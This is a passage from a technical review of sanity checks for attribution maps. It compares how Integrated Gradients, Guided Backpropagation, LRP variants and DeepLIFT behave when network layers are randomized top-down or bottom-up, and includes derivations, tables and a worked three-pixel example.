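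By then the two teams agreed that the signed correlation falls to zero, but they still disagreed about whether to blame the attribution method or the way people display its output. The signed result can't settle this in favor of Integrated Gradients, because randomizing the top weights brings the expected signed correlation to zero at the first step, whatever role the lower layers play.

### Integrated Gradients without the input factor

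If the input factor causes the resemblance, removing it should make the resemblance go away. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues at Facebook AI tested this in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021). They compared ordinary Integrated Gradients with a version that uses only the averaged gradients, without multiplying them by $x - \bar x$. They randomized an Inception image classifier from the top down, with ten random draws per stage.

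From the third stage on, the maps without the input factor looked random, while those with it still showed the image. SSIM was almost half as high without the factor. The rank correlation was near zero for both versions from the first stage on, so that measure alone would have shown no difference between them. Seven other methods, in versions without the input factor, gave similar results. All those that leave the backward pass unmodified were sensitive to the weights.

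Kokhlikyan and colleagues then repeated the test on text. They fine-tuned the language model BERT to classify sentences from film reviews in the SST2 dataset as positive or negative. BERT represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a vector, so a token's score is the sum of the attributions over the vector's entries. Both versions of Integrated Gradients were sensitive to randomization on this task, with a median cosine similarity close to zero between the maps before and after. Kokhlikyan and colleagues explain that positive and negative attributions cancel in the sum, and that word vectors have no visible structure comparable to the outline of a bird. They conclude that attribution maps are more sensitive to the weights for text than for images.

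The comparison gives this conclusion less support than it seems to, because it uses SSIM for images and cosine similarity for text. The median rank correlation was near zero for both. Cosine similarity also changes sign when a map does, so randomizing the top weights should center it on zero from the first stage, as it does the signed rank correlation. The image experiment is better evidence because it uses the same measure with and without the input factor.

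Kokhlikyan and colleagues also measured infidelity, which is high when attributions misestimate how the output changes under small changes to the input. For ordinary Integrated Gradients on Inception, it rose from 2.8 to more than 12 million after three stages of randomization. They suspect that random weights make the network's function less smooth, so the gradients become noisier and the sum approximates the integral less well. If so, some of the change in a map may come from numerical error rather than from the loss of what the network had learned. On BERT, infidelity stayed low throughout randomization.

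### Tasks on which Guided Backpropagation passes

Yona and Greenfeld, in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, raise a different objection, which also applies to Guided Backpropagation. An MNIST image contains a digit and nothing else. If a random network responds to the digit at all, its map will highlight the digit, as should a correct map of the trained network. The two maps then agree because of the task, so their agreement is little evidence about the attribution method. ImageNet photographs may have the same problem, since many show a single object near the center.

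They formalize this with a causal graph. The task $T$ determines both the images $X$ and the trained model $M$, and the map depends on the image and the model. The task is therefore a common cause that can distort the measured effect of the model on the map. To remove the distortion, one averages over the tasks to which an image could belong:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(E(x; M_t) - E(x; M')\big)\,\Pr(T = t \mid X = x)$$

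Here $E$ is the attribution map, $M_t$ is a network trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is a random network. The 2018 test includes only natural tasks, such as naming the digit. Yona and Greenfeld see no reason for this restriction and design tasks for which the correct map is unlikely to match a random network's map.

In the simplest case, they delete the bottom half of a digit with probability one half and train a network to detect the deletion. An intact digit is a valid input for both this task and ordinary MNIST. When they apply Guided Backpropagation to an intact digit, the map from the network trained to detect deletions clearly differs from the random network's map.

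Another set of images has a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing added to the digit. One network learns to identify what was added and a second learns to identify the digit, each with a test accuracy of 0.99. Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlight the shape for the first network and the digit for the second. This is stronger evidence than a comparison with a random network because it shows that the map for the same image depends on what the network learned.

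For a more natural task, Yona and Greenfeld put two small ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon. One picture comes from one of five classes that determine the label, and the other from one of five that don't. After fine-tuning, the image classifier ResNet18 labels about 77 percent of the pairs correctly. Both attribution methods then highlight only the espresso, but they highlight both pictures for a random network and for the network before fine-tuning.

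The evidence consists of example pictures without similarity scores, and the comparison with random weights uses only fully random networks. Still, a few clear examples are enough to refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation never depends on the weights. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) likewise treats a failed test as evidence about a particular combination of method, network and task, not about the method in general.

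The drawback is that the test is very easy to pass, because a clear difference on one invented task is enough to make the effect nonzero. Knowing that Guided Backpropagation works on half-deleted digits is also of little use to someone who applies it to an ordinary photo classifier.

### Guided Backpropagation as partial recovery of the input

Nie, Zhang and Patel gave a mathematical account of Guided Backpropagation before most of these disputes, in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018). They started from the observation that the method's maps hardly change when the target class changes. They found the same with DeconvNet, an older method that also blocks negative backward signals but, unlike Guided Backpropagation, ignores which units were off on the forward pass.

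They analyze a small random network with $N$ filters, a ReLU and one dense layer, in which every unit connects to every class score. Take a single image patch $y$. A filter $w^{(i)}$ responds to it if $w^{(i)} \cdot y > 0$, and a weight $V_i$ connects that response to the class score. Up to a scale factor, Guided Backpropagation draws the following at the patch's position:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max(V_i, 0)\; w^{(i)}\; \mathbf{1}\big[w^{(i)} \cdot y > 0\big]$$

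If the filters are random, they point in all directions equally often, but the sum includes only those on the same side as $y$. Their sideways components cancel, so their average points along $y$. With independent normal weights of standard deviation $c$, the average term is

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \cdot \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y \rVert}$$

The method therefore produces a rescaled copy of the patch. Overlapping copies from all positions add up to approximate the photograph, whichever class one chooses. The plain gradient uses $V_i$ instead of $\max(V_i, 0)$. Because $V_i$ averages zero, the copies cancel, leaving only noise.

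The argument holds only if there are enough filters for the averages to be accurate, and the required number grows with filter size. For filters of 3 by 3 pixels and three colors, Nie and colleagues estimate that around a thousand are enough for an error below 0.1. A dense network should need far more units, because each unit takes the whole image as input. They confirmed this on a photograph of a tabby cat: a dense network with 70,000 hidden units gave a worse picture than a convolutional one with 64 filters, even though they had shrunk the photograph for the dense network.

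Training changes the result, because trained filters no longer point in all directions. Many first-layer filters respond to edges, so patches without edges disappear from the map. Higher convolutional layers remove more patches, leaving Guided Backpropagation to recover only part of the photograph. Nie and colleagues argue that nearly the same patches remain for every class, because the units of the first dense layer in VGG-16 have similar incoming weights. They support this step with histograms for only two units, which is thin evidence, but a larger experiment also suggests that the class has little effect. Over 10,000 ImageNet images, the average distance between the maps for two random classes was much smaller for Guided Backpropagation than for the plain gradient.

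### Randomizing only some layers of VGG-16

If the convolutional layers select the patches and the dense layers contribute almost nothing, randomizing the dense layers should barely change the map. Nie and colleagues tested this by loading trained weights into VGG-16 up to a given layer and leaving all layers above it random, which produces the same networks as top-down randomization. The Guided Backpropagation map looked almost the same whether the network was fully trained or trained only up to the first layer of the fifth and last convolutional block. With fewer trained layers, more of the background reappeared in the map.

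They also randomized single layers. Randomizing only the first convolutional layer made the map blurry. Randomizing a layer in the third block gave a clean map that included much of the background, and randomizing one in the fifth gave a clean map without it. The lower convolutional layers thus matter more to the map than the upper ones. The results are maps for a few photographs, without scores, but randomizing only the first layer is also the first step of a bottom-up run, and it visibly changed the map.

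This conflicts with the longer 2018 paper, in which Guided Backpropagation maps stayed almost unchanged whichever layer was random. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) report that they got different maps and confirmed a bug in that paper's code, which had kept the Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps identical when early layers were random. The bug that affected the original top-down result therefore probably affected the single-layer result too.

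The account also helps reconcile Yona and Greenfeld's results with the 2018 failures. Guided Backpropagation can highlight a digit and omit the rectangle beside it if the convolutional layers have learned to filter out rectangles. On ordinary photographs, trained filters keep the object's outline and random filters keep the whole picture, including that outline, so their maps look alike. Neither team checked which layers do the filtering in the invented tasks.

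### Products of non-negative matrices

Sixt and colleagues found that many other modified backpropagation methods fail the top-down test, including several LRP rules, and for some of them they could prove why. Consider LRP-z⁺, which passes on only positive contributions. At each layer it multiplies the relevance from above by a matrix $Z_l^+$ whose entries are the shares that each unit below receives. No entry is negative. The map is the result of the whole chain,

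$$r_0 = Z_1^+ Z_2^+ \cdots Z_n^+\, r_n$$

where $r_n$ is the relevance at the top. The matrix for the bottom layer stands on the left and acts last.

Multiplying such matrices makes the columns of the product more and more alike. Each column of $AB$ is a mixture of the columns of $A$ with non-negative weights, so it lies between them. In geometric terms, the columns of $A$ span a cone, the columns of $AB$ lie inside it, and every further matrix narrows the cone. In the limit the product has rank one, which means that all its columns point in the same direction $c$:

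$$C = c\,\gamma^{\top}, \qquad C v = (\gamma^{\top} v)\, c$$

The output is a multiple of $c$ for any vector $v$ passed down from the upper layers, so those layers can change only the scale and sign of the map.

For example, take layers of two units and let every layer have the matrix

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.4 \\ 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \quad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.61 & 0.52 \\ 0.39 & 0.48 \end{pmatrix}, \quad A^3 \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.583 & 0.556 \\ 0.417 & 0.444 \end{pmatrix}$$

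The cosine of the angle between the two columns rises from 0.84 to 0.98 and then to 0.999. If one unit of relevance enters three such layers from above, the first pixel receives between 0.556 and 0.583 of it, however the upper layers divide the unit between the two outputs, so the first pixel always ranks above the second.

Replacing the bottom matrix changes the result much more. If its columns become $(0.2, 0.8)$ and $(0.5, 0.5)$, the first pixel's share drops to between 0.317 and 0.344, and the ranking reverses. In a real network, new bottom weights would also change the activations and therefore the matrices above. But those matrices could only mix the two new columns, so the first pixel's share would still lie between 0.2 and 0.5.

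Negative entries can prevent the convergence. If we change the 0.4 in $A$ to −0.4, the columns of $A^3$ are about $(0.103, 0.345)$ and $(-0.46, -0.012)$. They point in very different directions, so the relevance from the layers above still determines which pixel gets the larger score and with which sign.

Sixt and colleagues prove convergence for an infinite sequence of non-negative matrices that approaches a limit, provided that the limit has no zero column and no two orthogonal columns. The conditions matter because a matrix with orthogonal columns, such as the identity, can keep signals separate indefinitely. Similarly, convolutional layers with filters one pixel wide never mix neighboring positions. Their convergence is only local, so the upper layers can still make one region of the map stronger than another but can't change the pattern within a region. Wider filters overlap and mix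 positions, though more slowly than dense layers do.

Real networks have a finite number of layers, so the speed of convergence matters too. In a simulation with random non-negative matrices of the sizes found in VGG-16, the columns of their product became identical, within the computer's precision, after seven multiplications.

### How much information survives the backward pass

To measure the effect in trained networks, Sixt and colleagues placed two random relevance vectors at an upper layer, propagated both down using a method's rules, and computed the cosine similarity of the results at each layer. They call this measure cosine similarity convergence. A value of 1 means that the two resulting vectors point in the same direction, so the relevance at the upper layer no longer affects the pattern. They used five random vectors for each of 200 images, on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small six-layer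 network.

| Method | What it passes backward | Do the vectors converge? |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-z⁺, Deep Taylor Decomposition, Excitation Backprop | Positive contributions only | Yes, and the theorem applies |
| LRP-β with β = 1 | Both signs, with positive contributions weighted 2 to 1 | Yes |
| LRP-β with β = 4 | Both signs, weighted 5 to 4 | Less strongly on VGG-16, considerably on ResNet-50 |
| PatternNet, PatternAttribution | Signals along directions estimated from the data | Yes |
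| Guided Backpropagation, DeconvNet, RectGrad | Positive or large signals only | Yes, but the theorem doesn't cover them |
| Gradient × input (LRP-ε without ε) | Both signs | No |
| DeepLIFT | Both signs, which influence each other | No |

All the methods marked "yes" except LRP-β with β = 4 reached a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. The median for LRP-z⁺ exceeded 0.999999 even on the small network. The theorem doesn't cover Guided Backpropagation because blocking negative signals makes the backward pass nonlinear. Sixt and colleagues refer to the input-recovery account for this method. For PatternAttribution, they have measurements from a single set of patterns but no proof.

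DeepLIFT, the only modified backpropagation method in the study without this problem, tracks positive and negative relevance separately but lets each contribute to the other through negative weights. To test whether this exchange was the reason, Sixt and colleagues removed it. The two chains then behaved like chains of non-negative matrices, and the vectors converged. This experiment supports the explanation better than the list of failures does, because it changes only the part of the method that, according to the theory, prevents convergence.

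The top-down test split the methods into the same groups. On VGG-16 and ResNet-50, SSIM stayed close to 1 for the converging methods even after some convolutional layers were randomized, while the other methods' maps changed. For LRP-z⁺ and Deep Taylor Decomposition, randomizing the last layer sometimes reversed the sign of the whole map. Sixt and colleagues therefore also compared the original map with the inverted map and kept the higher score. This raises the scores, but it is appropriate here because a sign reversal is one of the few changes that the upper layers can still make.

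The converging methods are also insensitive to the class. The SSIM between the map for the correct class and the map for a random class was very close to 1 for these methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. On a photograph with a cat and a dog, LRP-z⁺ gave almost the same map for "Persian cat" as for "King Charles spaniel". Sixt and colleagues think that few people noticed because the usual test images contain a single object, and because it is easy to blame the network rather than the method for an odd explanation. They add that the problem may not matter where low-level features are enough, as in brain scans for Alzheimer's disease.

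A common remedy uses LRP-ε in the dense layers and LRP-β in the convolutional layers. On VGG-16, the resulting maps changed under randomization, but mostly in how strongly they highlighted each region of the image. On ResNet-50, the remedy didn't prevent the global convergence. A map that changes under top-down randomization may therefore still carry little information from the upper layers.

### What follows for the two orders

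Top-down randomization doesn't affect the forward pass through the layers that are still trained, so a converging method's matrices for those layers stay the same. Only the relevance that enters them from above changes. The chain of matrices turns almost any incoming relevance into the same pattern, so the similarity score should stay high until only a few trained layers are left, which means the method fails the test.

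Bottom-up randomization starts with the matrix that acts last and most influences the final pattern. The score can therefore drop at the first step and change little afterward, as the randomization reaches layers that hardly affect the map. A reader who takes an early drop as a sign of dependence on the weights will probably pass the method, although its map is almost independent of the layers that distinguish a cat from a dog. The plain gradient should also change early, so a bottom-up run may not separate it from such a method. Full randomization may not separate them either, because it also randomizes the bottom layer.

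The drop in similarity is likely but not certain, because it depends on how much randomizing the bottom layer changes the map. Guided Backpropagation recovers the whole photograph with random filters and part of it with trained ones, and those two maps may be rated as close under some similarity measures.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) objects that the earlier theories describe known behavior but predict nothing new. The expected difference between top-down and bottom-up randomization is a new prediction, and a bottom-up test of a converging method could refute it. Neither Nie and colleagues nor Sixt and colleagues ran such a test, since they randomized either from the top down or one layer at a time.

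## 2022 to 2023: why explanations survive random upper layers

### Poor under randomization, good under occlusion

At the computer vision conference CVPR 2023, Binder and colleagues reported that Guided Backpropagation and several LRP variants score badly under top-down randomization but clearly beat the gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients in an occlusion test, which measures how well a method finds the pixels on which a prediction depends. One would expect a method to be bad at finding these pixels if the upper layers hardly influence its maps.

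An occlusion test covers the pixels that an attribution map ranks highest and measures how far the prediction falls. If the map correctly identifies the pixels that matter to the prediction, the prediction should fall quickly. Binder, Weber and colleagues describe their version of the test in the supplement to their paper. They make a blurred copy of the photograph, find the 30 patches with the highest average attribution, and replace them one by one with the matching patches from the copy. Blurring removes texture but preserves color, so the altered image stays closer to real photographs than one with random squares would. The patches are 15 pixels wide in the main experiment and 8 in a repeat. Thirty of the larger patches cover at most about 13 percent of a 224 by 224 pixel input.

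Binder and colleagues ran both tests on three image classifiers (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0) with 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They repeated the occlusion test on 4,000 more ImageNet photographs and on 5,000 from MSCOCO, a dataset of everyday scenes that often contain several objects. The LRP variants again outperformed the gradient-based methods.

They randomized the network block by block, from the fully connected layer down, and compared the maps by SSIM. For ResNet-50, the procedure they describe ends after the 16th block, which leaves the first convolutional layer trained. A method that depends mainly on that layer should change most when it is randomized, so the ResNet-50 curve omits the step that would help such a method most.

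The disagreement surprised Binder and colleagues because both tests gradually destroy something a good explanation should reflect, either the input or the model. They explain the disagreement in two ways. First, the similarity measures favor noisy maps. Second, a network with random upper layers keeps part of its old behavior, so a faithful explanation of it should partly resemble the original one. They support this second claim with separate arguments about ignored pixels, skip connections and large activations.

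The gap is puzzling only if the occlusion test can be trusted, and there are reasons for caution. Binder and colleagues concede that partly blurred photographs are somewhat implausible inputs and that covering pixels another way would give different scores. Blurring also changes a photograph most at edges and texture, which is where Guided Backpropagation highlights pixels for almost any class. An edge detector might therefore do well in this test, but Binder and colleagues didn't include one. Sixt and colleagues also point to ROAR, a more computationally demanding test by Hooker and colleagues that removes the top-ranked pixels from the images and retrains the network on what is left. In that test, Guided Backpropagation did no better than Integrated Gradients, and both did worse than a random ranking of the pixels.

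### Pixels that the lower layers ignore

Like the 2018 workshop paper, Binder and colleagues split the network in two, but here $g$ stands for the upper layers:

$$f(x, \theta_R) = g\big(\phi(x), \theta_R\big)$$

The lower layers $\phi$ keep their trained weights, and the upper layers $g$ have random weights $\theta_R$. If the output of $\phi$ doesn't depend on a pixel, the network's output can't depend on it either, whatever the weights in $g$. A faithful method should give such a pixel a score of zero before and after randomization.

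By the chain rule, every term of the gradient contains the derivative $\partial \phi_k / \partial x_i$ of one of the lower layers' outputs $\phi_k$, so if all of these derivatives are zero, the gradient is zero too, whatever $g$ is. Integrated Gradients inherits this property. LRP has it because relevance travels mostly along connections with nonzero weights. Shapley values, which divide a score among features by averaging each feature's effect over all combinations of the others, have it by definition.

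Few pixels in a photograph have exactly no effect on the lower layers. But if all the derivatives $\partial \phi_k / \partial x_i$ for pixel $i$ are at most $\varepsilon$ in size, the gradient at that pixel is at most $\varepsilon \sum_k |\partial g / \partial \phi_k|$. The sum is the same for every pixel, so a pixel with a tiny $\varepsilon$ will usually remain near the bottom of the ranking. This can raise a similarity score a lot, as black pixels do on MNIST.

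Binder and colleagues tested the effect on a trained VGG-16, keeping everything from the input up to layer 12 and randomizing the rest. They used five random seeds and applied LRP to explain the correct class for three photographs: a tench (a fish), a golf ball and a church. Much of the explanations' structure survived in all three. The outline of the fish, the contours of the fingers, a face and hat, the flagstick, the ball and the hole still stood out, with positive or negative scores. The surface of the lake, the grass and the skin remained unimportant.

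They then left out the classifier and used LRP to explain the sum of the activations at layer 12. The lake and grass still had low scores, which supports the claim that the pattern of unimportant regions comes from $\phi$ and not from the upper layers.

The choice of attribution method weakens the evidence somewhat. In the convolutional layers, Binder and colleagues used LRP-γ, which gives extra weight to positive connections, with γ between 1.0 and 0.01 depending on the layer. Sixt and colleagues showed that rules favoring positive contributions tend to make the backward pass lose information from the upper layers. Some of the surviving structure may therefore come from the LRP rule, not from the network. Including the same pictures for a method without this problem, such as gradient × input, would have helped separate the two causes.

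The argument also implies only that unimportant pixels should stay unimportant, not that important ones should stay important, let alone keep the same order.

### Skip connections

Many modern networks contain skip connections, which copy the signal from below a group of layers and add it to the group's output. A block of a ResNet computes

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + R(h_l; \theta_R)$$

where $R$ stands for the block's own layers. If we randomize those layers, $h_l$ still passes through unchanged. Binder and colleagues treat the layers above the block as approximately linear. With weights $t$, the class score becomes

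$$\hat f(x; \theta_R) = \underbrace{t^{\top} R(h_l; \theta_R)}_{A(x;\,\theta_R)} + \underbrace{t^{\top} h_l}_{B(x)}$$

Only $A$ depends on the random weights. If an attribution method $E$ is linear, meaning that the map of a sum is the sum of the maps, it gives $E\{A\} + E\{B\}$, and $E\{B\}$ stays the same. A method could lower its similarity score further only by adding noise or dropping a valid part of the explanation.

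Binder and colleagues tested this on ResNet-34 by randomizing one convolutional layer at a time, in four different places. For each of three photographs, they plotted all 1,000 class scores before randomization against the scores afterward, and the two were clearly correlated. They then examined the LRP maps for a layer in the last block, using LRP to separate the part that came through the skip connection from the part that came through the random layer. The part from the skip connection hardly changed, and although the part from the random layer changed a great deal, it was weaker to begin with, so the full map looked almost the same.

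Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, had already measured how well networks classify images after a single layer loses its trained weights. They distinguished between re-initialization, which restores the random weights a layer had before training, and re-randomization, which draws new ones. Parameter randomization tests use re-randomization. In a small fully connected network for MNIST, re-randomizing any layer reduced accuracy to chance. In ResNets, many residual blocks tolerated both treatments, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to skip connections that dominate the blocks' own layers. Re-initializing one block of an ImageNet ResNet-152 raised the error rate only from 31.7 to 32.4 percent on average.

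The same experiments also show the limits of this argument. The final linear layer of a ResNet was not robust to re-randomization, and on ImageNet, neither were many blocks of smaller networks such as ResNet-18. Damage also accumulates across layers, so a ResNet-152 performed badly when Zhang and colleagues reset all its individually robust layers together. It performed much better when they reset a different selection of about half the layers.

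These results matter because top-down randomization always begins with the final layer and never restores it. In the formula above, $t$ is then random, so $B(x)$ changes along with $A(x;\theta_R)$ and the explanation no longer has a constant part. Binder and colleagues apply the conclusion to tests that randomize a single layer, where it holds. Hedström and colleagues later extend the argument beyond those tests when they list skip connections among the reasons why top-down randomization changes explanations so little. In a top-down run, skip connections still carry trained features upward without scrambling them, but random weights then determine how those features affect the output.

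The argument affects how to interpret the independent randomization by Adebayo and colleagues. In a network with skip connections, a map that hardly changes may mean only that the randomized layer contributed little to the score.

### Large activations

The remaining argument applies to any ReLU network, with or without skip connections. Take one unit in the lowest randomized layer. Its inputs are activations from the trained layers below, and none of them is negative. Suppose that we can pick out a set $X_L$ of large activations and a set $X_S$ of small ones, such that every large one is at least $K$ times as big as every small one:

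$$\min_{x \in X_L} x \;\ge\; K \max_{x \in X_S} x$$

The unit's new weights $w$ are random draws from a normal distribution with mean zero. Let $S_L$ be the sum of $w x$ over the large activations and $S_S$ the sum over the small ones. Binder and colleagues ask how likely it is that the small activations contribute at least as much as the large ones, $0 < S_L \le S_S$. Their Theorem 2 gives the answer as the tail of a Cauchy distribution:

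$$P(Z \ge K) = \frac12 - \frac1\pi \arctan\!\left(\frac{K}{\gamma}\right), \qquad \gamma = \sqrt{\frac{|X_S|}{|X_L|}}$$

Here $|X_S|$ and $|X_L|$ are the numbers of activations in the two sets. If the sets are the same size, γ is 1, and the probability is about 6.3 percent for $K = 5$ and 3.2 percent for $K = 10$.

In the proof, each sum is normally distributed with mean zero and a variance proportional to the sum of its squared activations, so the ratio $S_S / S_L$ has a Cauchy distribution with scale $\sqrt{\sum x_s^2 / \sum x_l^2}$. Because each small activation is at most $1/K$ of each large one, this scale is at most $\gamma / K$. Substituting that bound into the probability that the ratio is at least 1 gives the formula.

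The published statement and the proof differ in two details. The proof uses an upper bound for the scale, so the formula is an upper bound for the probability, not its exact value. The proof in the supplement also assumes that $S_L$ is positive, so its result is conditional on that. The theorem's event includes $S_L$ being positive, which happens only half the time, so the event's probability is half as large. Both corrections make the theorem slightly stronger.

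In a map of absolute values, small activations can also overtake large ones when either contribution is negative. The relevant event is then $|S_S| \ge |S_L|$, which is twice as likely as the formula implies. The relative size of the sets also matters, because a trained layer usually has far more small activations than large ones. The table shows upper bounds for each case.

| Case | $K = 5$ | $K = 10$ |
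|---|---|---|
| Formula, sets of equal size | 6.3% | 3.2% |
| $0 < S_L \le S_S$, sets of equal size | 3.1% | 1.6% |
| $\lvert S_S\rvert \ge \lvert S_L\rvert$, sets of equal size | 12.6% | 6.3% |
| Formula, ten times as many small activations | 18.0% | 9.7% |

Comparing the average contribution per activation instead of the sum inverts the fraction in γ. Ten times as many small activations then reduce the probability for $K = 5$ to about 2 percent. Binder and colleagues consider averages the better comparison for judging whether two regions of a map would look equally bright.

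To find realistic values of $K$ and γ, they recorded the activations of ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0 on 1,000 ImageNet images. They compared the top 5, 10 or 15 percent of activations in each layer with the bottom 10 to 50 percent. The resulting probabilities were low, and almost zero in some layers of ResNet-50. One reason is that at least 30 percent of activations are exactly zero in most layers of ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121. EfficientNet-B0 doesn't quite fit the theorem because its activation function can be negative. The comparison also leaves out the activations between the two groups, which make up at least 35 percent of each layer and would overtake the largest ones more often.

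### From activations to attribution maps

Theorem 2 concerns only the forward pass of a single unit. To reach a conclusion about explanations, Binder and colleagues need a link between the size of a contribution and the size of an attribution score. They use a monotonicity property. If two inputs feed only into the same unit, and that unit has positive relevance, then

$$w_i x_i \ge w_j x_j > 0 \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; |R(x_i)| \ge |R(x_j)|$$

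They prove this for gradient × input, Shapley values and LRP-β. The proof for gradient × input takes one line, because each score is $w_i x_i$ times a factor that both inputs share. So if large activations dominate the forward pass, they should also dominate the map, and the regions of the photograph that produced them will stand out whatever random weights the upper layers have.

The plain gradient isn't on this list. Its score for an input to the unit is $w_i$ times the shared factor, without $x_i$, so a large activation does not raise the score. An input with a weight of 0.1 and an activation of 10 contributes 1 to the unit but has a smaller gradient than an input with a weight of 0.5 and an activation of 1. This may be one reason gradient maps change so readily under top-down randomization.

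Guided Backpropagation isn't on the list either, because its rule depends on whether a unit was on, not on the size of its activation. Binder and colleagues open their case with this method and say that their theoretical result fits the maps they see with it. Even if it does, it doesn't explain those maps. The better explanation remains the one by Nie and colleagues, that Guided Backpropagation partly reconstructs the input.

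The supplement describes another property that random weights preserve. In a ReLU network without positive biases, an additive method's scores sum to a positive number whenever the class score is positive, so positive evidence outweighs negative evidence in every layer. After top-down randomization, this helps explanations survive only some of the time, because random weights of either sign make the class score about as likely to be negative as positive.

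### An example with three pixels

We can see these effects in a network small enough to calculate by hand. It has three pixels, two hidden units and one output:

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}(2x_1) + \text{ReLU}(x_2)$$

At $x = (1, 1, 1)$, the hidden units have activations of 2 and 1, and both output weights are 1. Gradient × input gives $(2, 1, 0)$. This is the right explanation, since the scores add up to the output of 3 and the network never uses the third pixel.

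For the first step of a top-down run, we replace the output weights with −0.5 and 0.8. The map becomes $(-1, 0.8, 0)$. Ranked by absolute value, the pixels keep their original order, so the absolute rank correlation is 1, which on its own would suggest that the explanation ignores the random weights. The signed rank correlation is −0.5 because the first pixel, which was the strongest evidence for the class, is now the only evidence against it.

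For the first step of a bottom-up run, we restore the output weights and replace the weights of the two hidden units with $(0.3, -0.2, 0.9)$ and $(-0.4, 0.6, 0.5)$. Both units are still on, with activations of 1.0 and 0.7, and the map becomes $(-0.1, 0.4, 1.4)$. The third pixel now matters most and the first least. The absolute and signed rank correlations are both −1.

| | Map | Absolute rank correlation | Signed rank correlation |
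|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | (2, 1, 0) | | |
| Random output weights | (−1, 0.8, 0) | 1 | −0.5 |
| Random first layer | (−0.1, 0.4, 1.4) | −1 | −1 |

A different draw of the output weights $a$ and $b$ would give different numbers, but the map would always have the form $(2a, b, 0)$. The third pixel comes last in every absolute map, so the absolute rank correlation is 1 if $2|a|$ is larger than $|b|$ and 0.5 if it is smaller. For normally distributed weights, the first case has a probability of about 70 percent, so the average score is 0.85. With a random first layer, every order of the three pixels is equally likely and the average score is zero, excluding draws that switch off both hidden units.

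The same method is correct in both cases, but a researcher who expected a good explanation to score near zero would reject the method after a top-down step and accept it after a bottom-up step. The score of 0.85 comes entirely from the pixel that the lower layer ignores and the hidden unit whose activation is twice as large.

### The case for starting at the bottom

Binder and colleagues recommend bottom-up randomization only in passing, though it seems a natural recommendation after the theorem. They write that it "could exhibit different (and ecologically valid) properties" because it removes the strongly activated features that Theorem 2 starts from. In the conclusion they add that it might partly address the problem of large activations. Their November 2022 preprint contains only the first remark. Neither version contains a bottom-up experiment.

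We can infer the reasoning from their other arguments. Randomizing the bottom layer replaces the trained filters, which did not respond to the lake and the grass, with random filters that respond to different things. It also removes the large activations that the trained filters produced. Skip connections give less protection too, because a ResNet begins with ordinary convolutional layers that have no connection around them, so the input to the later blocks has already passed through random filters.

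Bottom-up randomization still leaves some similarity that has nothing to do with training. Theorem 2 holds for any layer with non-negative inputs, and a photograph's pixel values are non-negative unless the software shifts them first. With a random first layer, bright pixels are therefore likely to dominate dark ones in a gradient × input map, just as strong features dominate weak ones in a top-down run. The three-pixel example doesn't show this effect because all its pixels are equally bright. Adebayo and colleagues had seen the same effect when they multiplied a photograph by random vectors.

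It's also unclear in what sense the bottom-up order is "ecologically valid", a term from psychology for experiments that resemble real conditions. Binder and colleagues object to top-down randomization because it turns a trained model into an implausible one, and they don't see what practical use it represents. The same objection applies to bottom-up randomization, since nobody would deploy a network whose trained upper layers receive the output of random filters. A better defense of both orders is that they are meant to show whether a map depends on the weights, not to imitate real use.

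Hedström and colleagues, whose paper shares two authors with this one, turned the tentative remark into advice. They say it is preferable to randomize from the bottom up or to compare explanations only after all the layers are random. They give the same three reasons as Binder and colleagues but state them somewhat more strongly. For example, they write that randomizing the top layers causes only minor changes in the forward pass. This is true of the trained layers below, which don't change at all, but the output can change completely, as Binder and colleagues point out when they explain what Theorem 2 implies.

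### Two narrower tests

Binder and colleagues also suggest two ways to randomize from the top down while correcting for what that order preserves. One is to compare the maps only at pixels the model responds to. A researcher would find these by attributing an intermediate layer's activations to the input, as in the VGG-16 experiment, and keeping the pixels with nonzero scores.

In the three-pixel example, this would remove the third pixel. The other two stay in the same order about 70 percent of the time, which gives a correlation of 1, and otherwise switch order, which gives −1. The average absolute score therefore falls from 0.85 to 0.41. It doesn't fall to zero because the correction removes the effect of ignored pixels but not the advantage of the hidden unit with the larger activation. The correction also uses an attribution method to decide which pixels count, even though the test is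 meant to evaluate attribution methods. In a real network, someone would also have to choose a threshold, because scores of exactly zero are rare.

The other suggestion is to leave out the part of the explanation that doesn't depend on the random weights. For a ResNet, this means removing the relevance that came through the skip connection and comparing only what came through the random layers. This is possible for LRP and the gradient because one can follow their signals along each path. It isn't possible for methods that treat the network as a black box and only measure how the output responds to changes in the input. The test would therefore lose one of its attractions, which was that it could be used on every method.

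Binder and colleagues concede that each correction has to take account of a particular architecture, so the test is no longer universal. Anyone could run the 2018 version on any network and any attribution method without knowing how either worked. They proposed the corrections to make the scores agree better with occlusion tests, but they report no experiment with either one, so it remains open whether the corrections would do this.

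### Whether this excuses methods that ignore the upper layers

The three arguments show that a faithful explanation may remain fairly similar when the upper layers are random. However, they predict only partial similarity, while the explanations from Guided Backpropagation and LRP-z⁺ remain almost the same. The arguments therefore don't establish that these methods are faithful or that the test was at fault.

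In the three-pixel example, the new output weights kept the order of the absolute scores but changed the sign of the first pixel's score, and the correct map had to reflect this. A method that ignored the output weights would still give $(2, 1, 0)$. None of the three arguments justifies that map, which presents the first pixel as the main support for a score that it now lowers.

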